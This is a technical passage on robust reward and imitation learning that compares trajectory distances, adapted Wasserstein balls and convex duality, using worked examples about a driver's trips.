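If the radius is set to allow small errors at every step, the sum also lets the adversary make a single error of 2.0 on every trip. The Euclidean distance limits that error to 0.45, and the maximum limits it to 0.1. These limits apply to the average over trips, so even under the maximum the adversary may shift one trip in twenty by 2.0 at every step. The maximum suits a miscalibrated camera, which errs in the same way throughout, and the sum suits a sensor that occasionally misreads. None of the three distances suits independent noise well. Twenty independent errors with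 a standard deviation of 0.1 partly cancel and typically change the return by about 0.45, but the adversary can make them all push the return in the same direction and change it by 2.0.

If the adversary has to respect the dynamics, an error in one action usually changes later steps too. Suppose the driver steers 0.1 too far at step 5 and the car stays 0.1 off its line for the rest of the trip. That step and the 14 after it differ by 0.1 each, so the distance is 1.5 under the sum, 0.39 under the Euclidean distance and 0.1 under the maximum. An early error therefore uses more of the adversary's budget than a late one under the sum and the Euclidean distance.

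A designer could avoid this by comparing only the starting states and the actions, which determine the whole path when the dynamics are deterministic. A single slip of 0.1 in any action then adds 0.1 to the distance, but the Lipschitz constant has to be large enough to cover the slip's effect on later states. If errors persist unchanged, a slip in the first action can change the return by 20 times its size. If they grow by 10% per step, the factor is 52.

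Discounting also gives early errors more weight than late ones. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) compares two sequences by $\sum_t\gamma^t\delta_t$. This works well if the return uses the same discount factor, because its Lipschitz constant is then L again. If the return is undiscounted, the adversary favors late errors, which add less to the distance but affect the return as much as early ones. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error in the last of 20 steps adds only 0.135 of its size to the distance, so the constant is 7.4 L, and the worst-case drivers behave normally until the end of the trip.

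### Weighing states against actions

The step distance itself needs an exchange rate between states and actions:

$$\delta=c_S\,\|s-s'\|+c_A\,\|a-a'\|.$$

Leaving both weights at 1 is often a bad choice. If positions are in metres and steering angles in radians, turning the wheels by half a radian, which is close to full lock for many cars, adds as much to the distance as moving the car half a metre. Zhu and colleagues advise normalizing such units so that no coordinate dominates. One way is to divide each quantity by an error that would be unremarkable for it. If positions are divided by 0.5 metres and angles by 0.05 radians, half a metre adds 1 to the distance and half a radian adds 10.

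If the reward changes by at most $L_S$ per unit of state and $L_A$ per unit of action, the step reward has Lipschitz constant

$$L=\max\{L_S/c_S,\ L_A/c_A\}.$$

The adversary uses its budget to change either the states or the actions, whichever increases the loss more per unit of distance. As $c_S$ grows, it eventually changes only the actions. A large $c_S$ expresses the belief that the states are recorded accurately but the driver responds to them erratically, and it turns the problem into supervised learning with unreliable labels.

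However, if impossible paths are banned, a very high state cost can leave the learner with almost no protection. When different actions lead to different next states, fixing the states also fixes every action except the last, $a_{T-1}$, whose result isn't recorded. The adversary can then change only one action in twenty. Under deterministic dynamics, a very high action cost fixes the actions instead, and the adversary can only choose a different starting state.

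Discrete actions, such as keeping the lane or changing to the left or right, have no natural distance between them. The simplest remedy is to set the distance between any two different actions to a constant $\kappa$, so the adversary can swap up to $\varepsilon/\kappa$ actions per trip on average. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$, that is one swap in ten trips. If a cloned policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 and the substitute 0.01, each swap raises the log loss by $\log 90 \approx 4.5$, so the average penalty is 0.45 per trip. Setting $\kappa$ to infinity rules out swaps, which amounts to assuming that every recorded action is right.

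The penalty for swapping one action for another can also reflect how much they differ, for example 1 between braking and coasting, 1 between coasting and accelerating, and 2 between braking and accelerating. A penalty of 5 for the last pair would break the triangle inequality, because swapping braking for coasting and then coasting for accelerating adds up to only 2. Replacing each penalty with the smallest total over any chain of swaps between the two actions fixes this.

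### Feature totals and learned embeddings

For a linear reward, the most direct choice is to compare feature totals, $d_\Phi(\tau,\tau')=\|\Phi(\tau)-\Phi(\tau')\|$. The distances of 4, 7 and 10 among the driver's three paths are the rounded Euclidean distances between their totals. With this choice, the Lipschitz constant depends only on $\theta$, not on the horizon. The horizon still affects the distance, because an error of 0.1 in a feature at each of the 20 steps shifts that feature's total by 2.0.

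This distance is only a pseudometric, because two different paths with the same totals are at distance zero. The adversary can therefore swap such paths without using any of the radius. If the paths share a starting state and the reward is linear, the swap is harmless because it leaves the suboptimality loss unchanged. If the starting states differ, the best attainable return may differ too, so the designer should add a separate term for the starting state to the distance. The swaps can be very damaging for behavioral cloning, because two trips with equal progress and closeness may contain entirely different actions. The worst-case log loss can then exceed the ordinary loss even at a radius of zero.

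Learned embeddings have the same weakness, but it is harder to inspect. Yang and colleagues' latent space places states that lead to one another close together. Zhu and colleagues describe a related method that compares pairs, each made up of a state and the state a few steps later, so two cars in the same place count as different if they are heading different ways. A network can still map different states to the same point. If it discards the brake lights of the car in front, the adversary can switch them on and off without increasing the measured distance, and no finite radius limits the damage to a reward or policy that depends on them.

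Some learned costs are not symmetric either. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a cost based on how hard it is to reach one state from another. It obeys the triangle inequality but can differ between the two directions, as on a one-way street. The designer then has to choose whether to measure the adversary's change from the recorded path to the altered one or the reverse. Cosine dissimilarity, a popular choice for image features, instead violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 0.29 between each neighboring pair but 1 between the first and last, which is more than the two steps combined.

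### Paths that run at different speeds

Step-by-step metrics compare what happens at the same moment, so they penalize delays heavily. Suppose the brisk driver covers 0.75 units of road per step, and on another day waits one step before doing the same. The positions then differ by 0.75 at 19 of the 20 steps, so the sum is about 14, but the return changes by only 0.75, the progress lost in one step. A slightly later reaction is entirely plausible, yet the sum puts the delayed path further from the original than the reckless driver's path was from the cautious driver's.

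One option is the order-free approach, which treats a path as a bag of states, puts weight 1/T on each of its T states, and takes the Wasserstein distance between two such bags. Zhu and colleagues describe its use for labelling unrewarded data, where each step's reward is the negative of its cost of matching the expert's states. If a state holds only positions, a car that pulls away from a queue has the same bag as one that joins it along the same road. Bags of transitions, which pair each state with the next, distinguish the two.

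Treating a path as a bag of state-action pairs discards their order, but this does not change a sum of per-step rewards. The return is also Lipschitz in this distance, with constant $T\,L$. The suboptimality loss does depend on order, because it compares the path's return with the best return from the first state, and reordering can change that state.

Dynamic time warping keeps the order but lets the paths stretch. Each step of one path must have at least one partner in the other, and the partners may not cross. If $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance between step i of one path and step j of the other, the cheapest way to match the first i steps with the first j costs

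$$D(i,j)=\delta(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

For the delayed driver this gives 0.75, exactly the progress lost. But the same flexibility stops it from being a true metric. *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching* gives an example with the series [1], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2]. The first two are 1 apart and the last two are 0 apart, so the triangle inequality requires the first and last to be at most 1 apart, but they are 2 apart. *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* (2018) removes the zero distances between different series by collapsing repeated values before the comparison, but the triangle inequality still fails.

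*Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (Lemire, 2008) shows that dynamic time warping can violate the triangle inequality even when the series have equal length. The counterexample applies directly to driving. Suppose three trips of 20 steps are compared only on the closeness feature. It is 0 throughout the first trip, 0.5 for a single step in the middle of the second, and 0.5 for all but the first and last steps of the third. The first and second trips are 0.5 apart, the second and third are 0 apart, and the first and third are 9 apart. The adversary can therefore stretch one step of tailgating into eighteen without adding any distance, which raises the closeness total from 0.5 to 9. The return thus has no Lipschitz constant under this distance. Collapsing repeated steps does not help, because it removes the durations that the driver's reward counts.

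How often the triangle inequality fails depends on the data. Lemire reports that earlier researchers found no violations in about 15 million triplets of voice recordings. He found none in 100,000 triplets of white noise, but 20% of random-walk triplets violated it. A vehicle's position drifts more like a random walk than like white noise, so the findings of no violations may not apply to driving.

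Replacing the sum over matched pairs in dynamic time warping with a maximum restores the triangle inequality. Without limits on how far the paths can be stretched in time, the result is the discrete Fréchet distance, a pseudometric. It still ignores how long a path stays at each state-action pair, so two paths at distance zero can still have different totals under an additive reward.

A common compromise lets step $i$ match step $j$ only if $|i-j|\le b$. This band prevents the beginning of one trip from matching the end of another while allowing modest differences in speed. *The DOPE Distance is SIC* (2022) notes that time warping is more likely to satisfy the triangle inequality in practice with such a band. Zhu and colleagues describe the same restriction for order-free matching, and a cost that compares short windows instead of single frames.

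Neither banded version is a metric, because both violate the triangle inequality. Suppose b = 1 and three trips of five steps each contain one brake tap, at step 2, 3 or 4 respectively. Under both methods, the middle trip is at distance zero from each of the others, because the taps can be matched. The taps at steps 2 and 4 cannot be matched, so the distance between those trips is positive. Lemire states a weaker triangle inequality for banded time warping when the distances between matched steps are summed. It says that the distance between two paths is at most $2b+1$ times the sum of their distances to a third path. The brake example contradicts this inequality if all three comparisons use the same band. The proof works if the outer pair is compared with a band of $2b$.

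| Distance | What it ignores | True metric on paths? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, Euclidean or maximum | Nothing, but it overcharges delays | Yes, if the step distance is |
| Feature totals | Order, and anything outside the features | Pseudometric |
| Order-free matching of steps | Order | Pseudometric |
| Banded matching | Order within the band | No |
| Dynamic time warping | Durations | No |
| Discrete Fréchet distance | Durations, and how often an error occurs | Pseudometric |
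| Learned embedding | Whatever the network discards | Usually a pseudometric at best |

If the cost is not a metric, the ball is still a well-defined set that the adversary can search, but the designer can no longer bound the total distance by adding up errors. If sensor error puts the recording 0.1 from the true path, and the next trip is 0.1 from that path, a metric guarantees that a radius of 0.2 around the recording reaches the next trip. Under time warping, the distance from the recording to the next trip could be many times larger.

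### What a path reveals before it ends

All these distances compare complete paths, but a driver has to act before knowing how the trip will end. The standard example compares two distributions over two-step paths of the car ahead. In the first, the car stays at the centre of its lane, at 0, and then swerves to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, it first drifts by $\varepsilon$ toward the side it will swerve to. Matching left with left and right with right moves every path by $\varepsilon$, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is $\varepsilon$.

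Suppose a driver who has seen the first step chooses a side for overtaking and receives a reward of 1 if that side turns out to be free. In the second world the drift reveals which side will be free, so the best policy always earns 1, whereas no policy in the first world earns more than 1/2 on average. The gap remains however small $\varepsilon$ is. *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance* (Bartl and Wiesel, 2022) attributes such gaps to the information available at each step, since two processes with similar distributions can allow very different sets of strategies.

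The adapted Wasserstein distance closes the loophole by restricting the transport plans. A plan is bicausal if, once the first t steps of one path are known, the first t steps of its partner say nothing more about how that path continues, and the same holds with the roles reversed. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) puts it as neither process being able to peek at the other's future. (A causal plan satisfies the condition in one direction only.) The distance is then

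$$\mathcal{AW}_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\Pi\ \text{bicausal}}\ \mathbb E_\Pi\Big[\sum_t\delta_t\Big].$$

In the example, the only bicausal plan pairs the paths independently. The first step contributes $\varepsilon$. At the second step, the paths in half the pairs swerve in opposite directions and are 2 apart, which adds 1. The adapted distance is therefore $1+\varepsilon$, consistent with the general formula in *Bounding adapted Wasserstein metrics* (Blanchet, Larsson and colleagues, 2024).

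The ordinary Wasserstein distance is enough for much of imitation learning. If the learner commits to a policy or reward and the loss of a single path changes gradually with the path, a small shift in the distribution of paths changes the average loss only slightly. With deterministic dynamics, the driver learns nothing along the way that they could not have worked out at the start.

The distinction matters when transitions are random and the loss compares the driver with the best policy. Suppose the driver picked the free side half the time in the world without the drift. No policy could have done better, so the loss should be zero. An adversary with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can add the drift to the recordings. If the learner then recomputes the best policy from the altered distribution, the driver appears to have ignored an obvious signal, and the loss rises to 1/2. Fixing the transition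 probabilities at their true values, where they are known, prevents this because the drift then does not predict which side is free.

Replacing the ordinary ball with an adapted one creates a problem when states are continuous, because two recorded trips almost never share exactly the same early states. In the empirical distribution, the first state therefore determines the rest of the trip, and a planner that relies on this distribution can act as if it knew the future. *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (2020) shows the effect in a two-step Gaussian random walk, where the optimal value of a stopping problem computed from samples does not converge to the true one. Larsson, Park and Wiesel (2025) explain in *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* that the empirical distribution does not converge to the true distribution in adapted distance.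 A small adapted ball around the demonstrations may thus exclude the true distribution however many demonstrations there are. One fix is to move the recorded states onto a grid that becomes finer as data accumulate, so that trips with similar beginnings share their possible continuations.

Another option is to assume that a small change in the past only slightly changes what is likely to happen next. Under such a Lipschitz condition, Blanchet and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{AW}_1\le C\sqrt{W_1}$, where C is a constant, so a small ordinary distance implies a small adapted distance. The drifting car violates the condition because moving it from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ shifts its next position by 2, a rate of $1/\varepsilon$.

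Sensor noise often makes the condition realistic. If the follower sees the first position with Gaussian noise ten times as large as the drift, the best guess about the swerve is right only 54% of the time. The designer must still impose the condition on the ambiguity set, because an adversary free to use any nearby distribution will choose one that violates it.

For Markov chains, the adapted distance with discounted step costs has a convenient recursive form. Calo and colleagues write the distance between two chains that start in x and y as

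$$V(x,y)=c(x,y)+\gamma\min_{p}\sum_{x',y'}p(x',y')\,V(x',y'),$$

where c is the cost of pairing the current states and p ranges over the joint distributions of the two next states. With c proportional to the difference in reward, this equals the bisimulation metric, an established measure of whether two states behave alike. That makes it attractive as a ground metric between states, but in reward learning the reward is the unknown. The metric would change with every candidate $\theta$, and so would the ball.

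### A separate budget for each component

A single radius lets the adversary put its whole budget wherever it does most harm. Structured ambiguity sets bound several components separately. In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) treat a random quantity with n independent components, build a ball of radius $\varepsilon_k$ around the data for each component, and combine them:

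$$\big\{Q_1\otimes\cdots\otimes Q_n:\ W_p(Q_k,\hat P_{N,k})\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{for every }k\big\}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the components are drawn independently, and $\hat P_{N,k}$ is the empirical distribution of component $k$. Each ball covers distributions on a lower-dimensional space, so it can shrink faster as data accumulate. If ball $k$ contains the true distribution of component $k$ with confidence $1-\beta_k$, the whole set contains the true joint distribution with confidence $\prod_k (1-\beta_k)$. With twenty components at 99% each, the overall confidence is 82%, and raising it to 95% requires 99.74% for each component.

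The twenty steps of a trip are unsuitable as components because they are not independent. Suppose half of all drivers tailgate for the entire trip and the other half never do. Half of drivers are then tailgating at any given step. If the steps were independent, a driver would tailgate throughout about once in a million trips. With steps as components, the structured set contains only distributions in which the steps are independent, so it excludes the true distribution whatever the radii.

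Independence is easier to justify for disturbances acting on a system. Chaouach and colleagues mention robots whose disturbances do not affect one another. If gusts of wind at different steps are also independent, a designer can give each gust its own ball, and the dynamics then turn the gusts into paths whose steps depend on one another.

Separate budgets do not require independence. The empirical distribution of whole paths stays at the centre, and a single transport plan must satisfy $\mathbb E_\Pi[\delta_t]\le\varepsilon_t$ at every step. These constraints are linear in the plan, so the set is convex. With a budget of 0.1 per step and L = 1, the expected return can fall by at most 2.0, the same as for a sum-metric ball of radius 2.0, but the adversary can no longer put a slip of 2.0 into the same step of every trip. The confidence result of Chaouach and colleagues depends on independence,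 so it does not extend to this set.

The same approach works for states and actions. With a budget of $\varepsilon_S$ for the total movement of states and $\varepsilon_A$ for that of actions, the return can fall by at most $L_S\varepsilon_S+L_A\varepsilon_A$. The designer can then specify the allowed errors in positions and steering angles in their own units, without choosing a conversion between metres and radians.

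## The convex dual for linear rewards

The adversary chooses among infinitely many distributions, so the learner cannot check them one by one. Duality reduces the problem to finding a single number, a multiplier that penalizes moving probability mass, and running one search over paths for each demonstration. For linear rewards, this search can have a simple solution, in which case the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

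### A price for transport

A transport plan splits the mass 1/N at each demonstration $\tau_i$ among one or more destinations. If $Q_i$ is the distribution of those destinations, the adversary solves

$$\sup_{Q_1,\ldots,Q_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E_{\tau\sim Q_i}[\ell_\theta(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb E_{\tau\sim Q_i}[d(\tau,\tau_i)]\le\varepsilon.$$

The budget ties the demonstrations together, because distance spent on one trip is no longer available for another. To separate them, drop the budget, charge the adversary a price $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of distance, and hand back a refund of $\lambda\varepsilon$. Any plan within the old budget costs at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the refund covers it and the adversary does at least as well as before. Without a budget, the best plan sends all the mass at $\tau_i$ to whichever path offers the most loss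 after the charge. The worst case is therefore at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ plus the average of these net gains, whatever the price. Strong duality says that the lowest such bound is exact:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell_\theta(\tau)]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{\tau\in\Xi}\big[\ell_\theta(\tau)-\lambda\,d(\tau,\tau_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

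In the driver example, with three brisk trips and one reckless trip, w = 1 and only the three real paths in the support, the suboptimality losses are 1 for cautious, 0 for brisk and 3 for reckless. Leaving a brisk trip alone yields 0, making it cautious yields $1-4\lambda$, and making it reckless yields $3-7\lambda$. The adversary would therefore turn every brisk trip reckless if $\lambda$ is below 3/7 and leave them all alone if it is above. The recorded reckless trip already has the largest loss, so it stays unchanged. For any radius below 5.25, the minimum lies at $\lambda=3/7$ and the worst case is $0.75+3\varepsilon/7$, or 1.18 at $\varepsilon=1$. The minimizing $\lambda$ is thus the extra loss from one more unit of radius. At a radius of 5.25 the adversary can turn all three brisk trips reckless, so the minimizing $\lambda$ drops to zero and the worst case stays at 3 for any larger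 radius.

With a finite list of paths, the equality is ordinary linear programming duality. Continuous states need a stronger theorem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that the worst case around an empirical distribution is a finite convex program if the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved strong duality without requiring concavity or a discrete center. Their theorem requires the loss to be upper semicontinuous, meaning it can jump if it takes the higher value at the jump, and to have a finite average under the center of the ball. Gao and Kleywegt released a very similar theorem a few days later for costs that are powers of a metric.

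Blanchet and Murthy also describe the adversary's best plan, if one exists. It moves mass from $\tau_i$ only to paths that maximize $\ell_\theta(\tau)-\lambda^\star d(\tau,\tau_i)$, where $\lambda^\star$ is the optimal multiplier, and it uses the whole transport budget whenever $\lambda^\star$ is positive. In the example, brisk and reckless tie at $\lambda^\star$, so the plan can move some of the brisk mass and leave the rest. A radius of 1 is enough to move a seventh of all trips.

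One of their conditions is that the transport cost can be zero only between identical points, which excludes some of the distances from the previous section. The distance between feature totals violates this condition, but if all trips start in the same state, the totals can serve as the points. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) requires only that the transport cost from a point to itself is zero. It also allows several transport costs with a budget for each, so a designer can, for example, limit changes to states and actions separately. The pricing argument then uses one price per budget.

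### The penalty on the weights

Suppose that every trip starts in the same state, so the best attainable return $V_\theta$ is the same for all of them. Let the ground metric be $\|\Phi(\tau)-\Phi(\tau')\|$, and let the adversary choose any vector of totals, whether or not a real path produces it. If the adversary changes the totals of trip i from $\Phi(\tau_i)$ to $\Phi(\tau_i)-v$, the inner search in the dual becomes

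$$V_\theta-\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau_i)+\sup_v\big[\theta\cdot v-\lambda\|v\|\big].$$

By the definition of the dual norm, $\theta\cdot v$ is at most $\|\theta\|_*\|v\|$, and some direction attains this. If $\lambda$ is below $\|\theta\|_*$, moving ever further in that direction raises the net gain without limit. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|\theta\|_*$, the adversary gains nothing by moving. The cheapest price that keeps the bound finite is therefore $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*$, and

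$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell_\theta(\tau)]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_\theta(\tau_i)+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

This formula applies a known result. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit earlier work with showing that, when the loss is linear in the uncertain quantity and the support is unrestricted, the worst-case risk is the nominal risk plus a regularization term. Here the uncertain quantity is the feature total.

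Consider a slower road on which the driver's trips have mean totals of (8, 2), for progress and closeness. With $\theta=(1,-1)$ the mean return is 6. A radius of 0.5 lowers it by half the dual norm of the weights:

| Metric on totals | Dual norm of (1, −1) | A worst-case mean | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of differences) | 1 | (7.5, 2) | 5.5 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | 1.41 | (7.65, 2.35) | 5.29 |
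| ℓ∞ (largest difference) | 2 | (7.5, 2.5) | 5.0 |

Under ℓ1 the adversary must divide the half unit between the features, whereas under ℓ∞ it can worsen each one by the full half unit. The suboptimality loss rises by as much as the return falls.

If the adversary may use only real paths, the same formula gives an upper bound, which can be loose. For the three paths above, the dual multiplier at w = 1 was 3/7, about 0.43. With unrestricted totals and the Euclidean metric, it is 1.41, more than three times as high, because the adversary can lower progress and raise closeness at once. No real alternative to the brisk trip does both.

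The same mathematics appears in related problems. Chen and Paschalidis recount a result from linear regression in which an adversary may disturb each column of the data up to its own limit. Minimizing the worst-case fitting error is the same as minimizing the ordinary fitting error plus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, weighted by those limits. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, switch the roles of reward and behavior by putting a Wasserstein ball around a distribution of rewards and choosing the policy with the best worst-case mean return. This worst-case mean equals the ordinary mean return minus the radius times the dual norm of the policy's discounted occupancy measure. With a Euclidean metric, the penalty favors policies that spread their visits over many state-action pairs.

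### Matching features within a tolerance

With one starting state, the maximum-entropy log loss also depends on the path only through $-\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau)$. By the same derivation, the worst-case log loss is therefore the average log loss plus $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, which is the objective of norm-regularized maximum-entropy learning.

A second use of duality shows what the penalty does to the predicted behavior. Write the penalty as the largest value of $\theta\cdot u$ over vectors u with $\|u\|\le\varepsilon$, and exchange the minimum over $\theta$ with the maximum over u. Under deterministic dynamics this gives

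$$\inf_\theta\Big\{\log\!\!\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal T(s_0)}\!\!e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\tau)}-\theta\cdot\bar\Phi+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\Big\}=\max_{p}\Big\{H(p):\ \big\|\mathbb E_p[\Phi(\tau)]-\bar\Phi\big\|\le\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the mean feature total of the demonstrations, p is a distribution over the real paths and H is its entropy. Without a ball, the model must reproduce the demonstrated feature averages exactly. With one, it may miss them by up to $\varepsilon$ in the ground metric, and it uses that freedom to be as random as possible.

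For the three brisk trips and the reckless one, the mean totals are (15.75, 4.5). Suppose the learner is free to set both weights and uses the ℓ∞ metric, so that each average may be off by $\varepsilon$:

| Radius | Cautious | Brisk | Reckless | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% | 25% | grow without limit |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 63% | 29% | (1.20, −0.73) |
| 0.5 | 29% | 33% | 38% | (0.04, 0) |

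At radius zero no finite weights are optimal, because the data contain no cautious trips and larger weights always make such trips less likely. A radius of 0.1 gives a finite solution, w = 0.73/1.20, or about 0.61. At 0.5, however, the learned reward gives closeness zero weight, and the model predicts more reckless trips than the driver made. The corresponding penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which is known to set weights to exactly zero. A larger ball weakens the inferred preferences, which does not necessarily make the driving safer.

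### When the ball changes nothing

The norm penalty does not affect which reward is learned when all candidate weights have the same dual norm. The following derivation of this result is not a published theorem. Suppose that, to exclude the zero reward, the candidate set contains only weights with $\|\theta\|_*=1$, where the norm is the dual of the ground metric. The worst-case loss of each candidate is then its ordinary average loss plus $\varepsilon$. Adding the same number to every loss does not change the ranking, so the learner picks the same reward at every radius. A larger radius therefore raises the reported worst-case loss without making the learned reward more robust.

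It is easy to cancel the effect of the Wasserstein ball by accident when normalizing the reward weights. Setting the largest absolute weight to 1, as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues do, cancels the effect of an ℓ1 ball. They also suggest non-negative weights that sum to 1, which cancel the effect of an ℓ∞ ball. Both cancellations require a common starting state and no binding support limits. The argument does not apply to their linear experiments, because the signals vary, the support limits apply, and the search covers weights near a known nominal reward. In those experiments, with ten noisy demonstrations and 50 variables each for signals and decisions, the robust estimate lowered the average suboptimality on new signals from 0.62 to 0.54.

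Changing the risk measure does not restore the effect. Under CVaR at level $\alpha$, the penalty becomes $(\varepsilon/\alpha)\|\theta\|_*$, which is still constant. A higher-order Wasserstein ball again gives $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ when the learner minimizes the mean loss. The policies of Ruan and colleagues can have the same problem. If their metric on rewards is the largest difference at any state-action pair, the penalty is the sum of all discounted visits. That sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the ball does not affect which policy is chosen.

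A different normalization restores an effect, though a rather arbitrary one. Suppose only the brisk trips are recorded, so every w between 0.5 and 1.5 fits perfectly. With a small ball, the penalty alone then determines which of these values is chosen. The table compares an adversary that can choose any totals, under the Euclidean metric, with one confined to the three real paths, where the other two are at rounded distances of 4 and 7 from brisk.

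| Normalization | Chosen w, any totals | Chosen w, real paths only |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on progress is 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Weight on closeness is −1 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Euclidean norm is 1 | anything from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.87 |

With unrestricted totals, the estimate still moves from one end of the interval to the other across the rows, even though every row uses the same data and the same Wasserstein ball. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the driver's choices, but the penalty and the robust estimate both depend on the scale.

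Confining the adversary to real paths is the better remedy. With the weight on progress set to 1, the penalty is the larger of the two rates in the earlier worst-case formula, $(3-2w)/4$ and $(6w-3)/7$. It is smallest at w = 33/38, where the two rates are equal. Changing the normalization divides both rates by the same number. One still falls with w, the other still rises, and they cross at the same point, so the minimum stays there. The best w now depends on features of the road, namely which alternatives the driver had and how far away they were.

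The ball also matters under two other changes to the setup. If the adversary can alter the starting state, the best attainable return changes too, and the penalty can be larger for rewards under which that return depends strongly on the starting state. In maximum-entropy learning, the size of the weights determines how random the behavior is, so the learner needs no normalization and the penalty affects the estimate directly, as in the earlier table.

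### The exact program with support limits

Theorem 5.2 of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues keeps the support limits and still gives a finite convex program. Let $s$ be the signal and $x$ the response. For the driver, $s$ is the starting state and $x$ is the rest of the path. The theorem assumes that convex conic constraints describe both, and that some pair $(s,x)$ satisfies all the constraints strictly. In the simplest case, the constraints are linear inequalities, $Cs\ge d$ for the signals and $Wx\ge Hs+h$ for the responses.

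Under these conditions the suboptimality loss of a linear reward is concave in (s, x). The return is linear in x, and the best attainable return is a concave function of s, because averaging the best responses to two signals gives a feasible response to the average signal. The adversary's search for each demonstration therefore maximizes a concave function over a convex set, and it has a dual of its own. Inserting that dual gives, for the mean loss and demonstrations that satisfy the constraints,

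$$\min_{\theta,\lambda,\phi_i,\mu_i,\gamma_i}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\phi_i\cdot(Cs_i-d)+(\mu_i+\gamma_i)\cdot(Wx_i-Hs_i-h)\Big]$$

subject to, for every i,

$$W^\top\gamma_i=-\theta,\qquad\left\|\begin{pmatrix}C^\top\phi_i-H^\top(\mu_i+\gamma_i)\\ W^\top\mu_i-\theta\end{pmatrix}\right\|_*\le\lambda,\qquad \phi_i,\mu_i,\gamma_i\ge0,\quad\theta\in\Theta.$$

(The paper states the program for an agent who minimizes a cost, which reverses the sign of $\theta$.)

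The variable $\gamma_i$ replaces the inner planner. Its smallest possible contribution to the objective is the suboptimality loss of demonstration i. The variables $\phi_i$ and $\mu_i$ account for the limits on signals and responses. If the starting state is fixed and $\mu_i=0$, the norm constraint becomes $\|\theta\|_*\le\lambda$, and the program reduces to the norm penalty. A positive $\mu_i$ can bring $\lambda$ below $\|\theta\|_*$, but it adds a term to the objective proportional to the distance between the demonstration and the limit. This term is zero if the demonstration already touches the limit. For instance, with $\theta=(1,-1)$ and the ℓ∞ metric, a single recorded trip on which the car never moved gives $\lambda=1$ instead of 2, because its progress cannot fall below zero. Adding a demonstration with room to lose progress would raise $\lambda$ again for a small radius, since all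 trips share the same $\lambda$ and the adversary perturbs the trips that have room.

The full theorem covers CVaR at any level and demonstrations that violate the constraints. When $\Theta$ fixes the largest absolute weight at 1, it is nonconvex but consists of two flat faces per weight, so the learner solves one program for each face and keeps the best result.

The theorem also applies to whole trajectories when the dynamics are linear, the admissible states and actions form convex sets of the required type, and the reward is linear in the states and actions. Each state is then a linear function of the starting state and the earlier actions, so the actions alone can serve as the response. The starting state adds to the return a term that no action affects, and this term cancels in the suboptimality loss. Any norm on the full path also defines a norm on the starting state and actions together.

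Theorem 5.3 gives the worst-case distribution for a fixed $\theta$. A second convex program splits each demonstration into at most two points and places them so that the average movement stays within the radius. The resulting distribution has at most 2N points and attains the worst case. In each pair, only one point contributes to the tail that CVaR averages. For the mean loss, one point per demonstration is enough because the loss is concave, so splitting a trip cannot raise its average. The three-path example needed a split only because no path lies between brisk and reckless. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues recommend the construction for stress tests. A designer can inspect the altered trips and would easily notice a car that slips backward between steps.

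### Where convexity ends

The exact program works because the adversary maximizes a concave function. With a quadratic cost, such as a penalty on squared steering, the function is no longer concave, because the demonstrated path's own cost enters the suboptimality loss with a positive sign. Theorem 6.1 proves the NP-hardness mentioned earlier, even for one data point, one possible signal and the mean loss. In the proof, an agent minimizes $x\cdot Qx$ over the cube $[-1,1]^n$, and the only demonstration is at the center. The radius is $\sqrt n$, which lets the adversary move all the mass anywhere in the cube. Finding the worst case therefore means maximizing $x\cdot Qx$ over the cube, a known NP-hard problem. The maximum lies at a corner, and with two action components at each of 20 steps there are $2^{40}$ corners, about a trillion.

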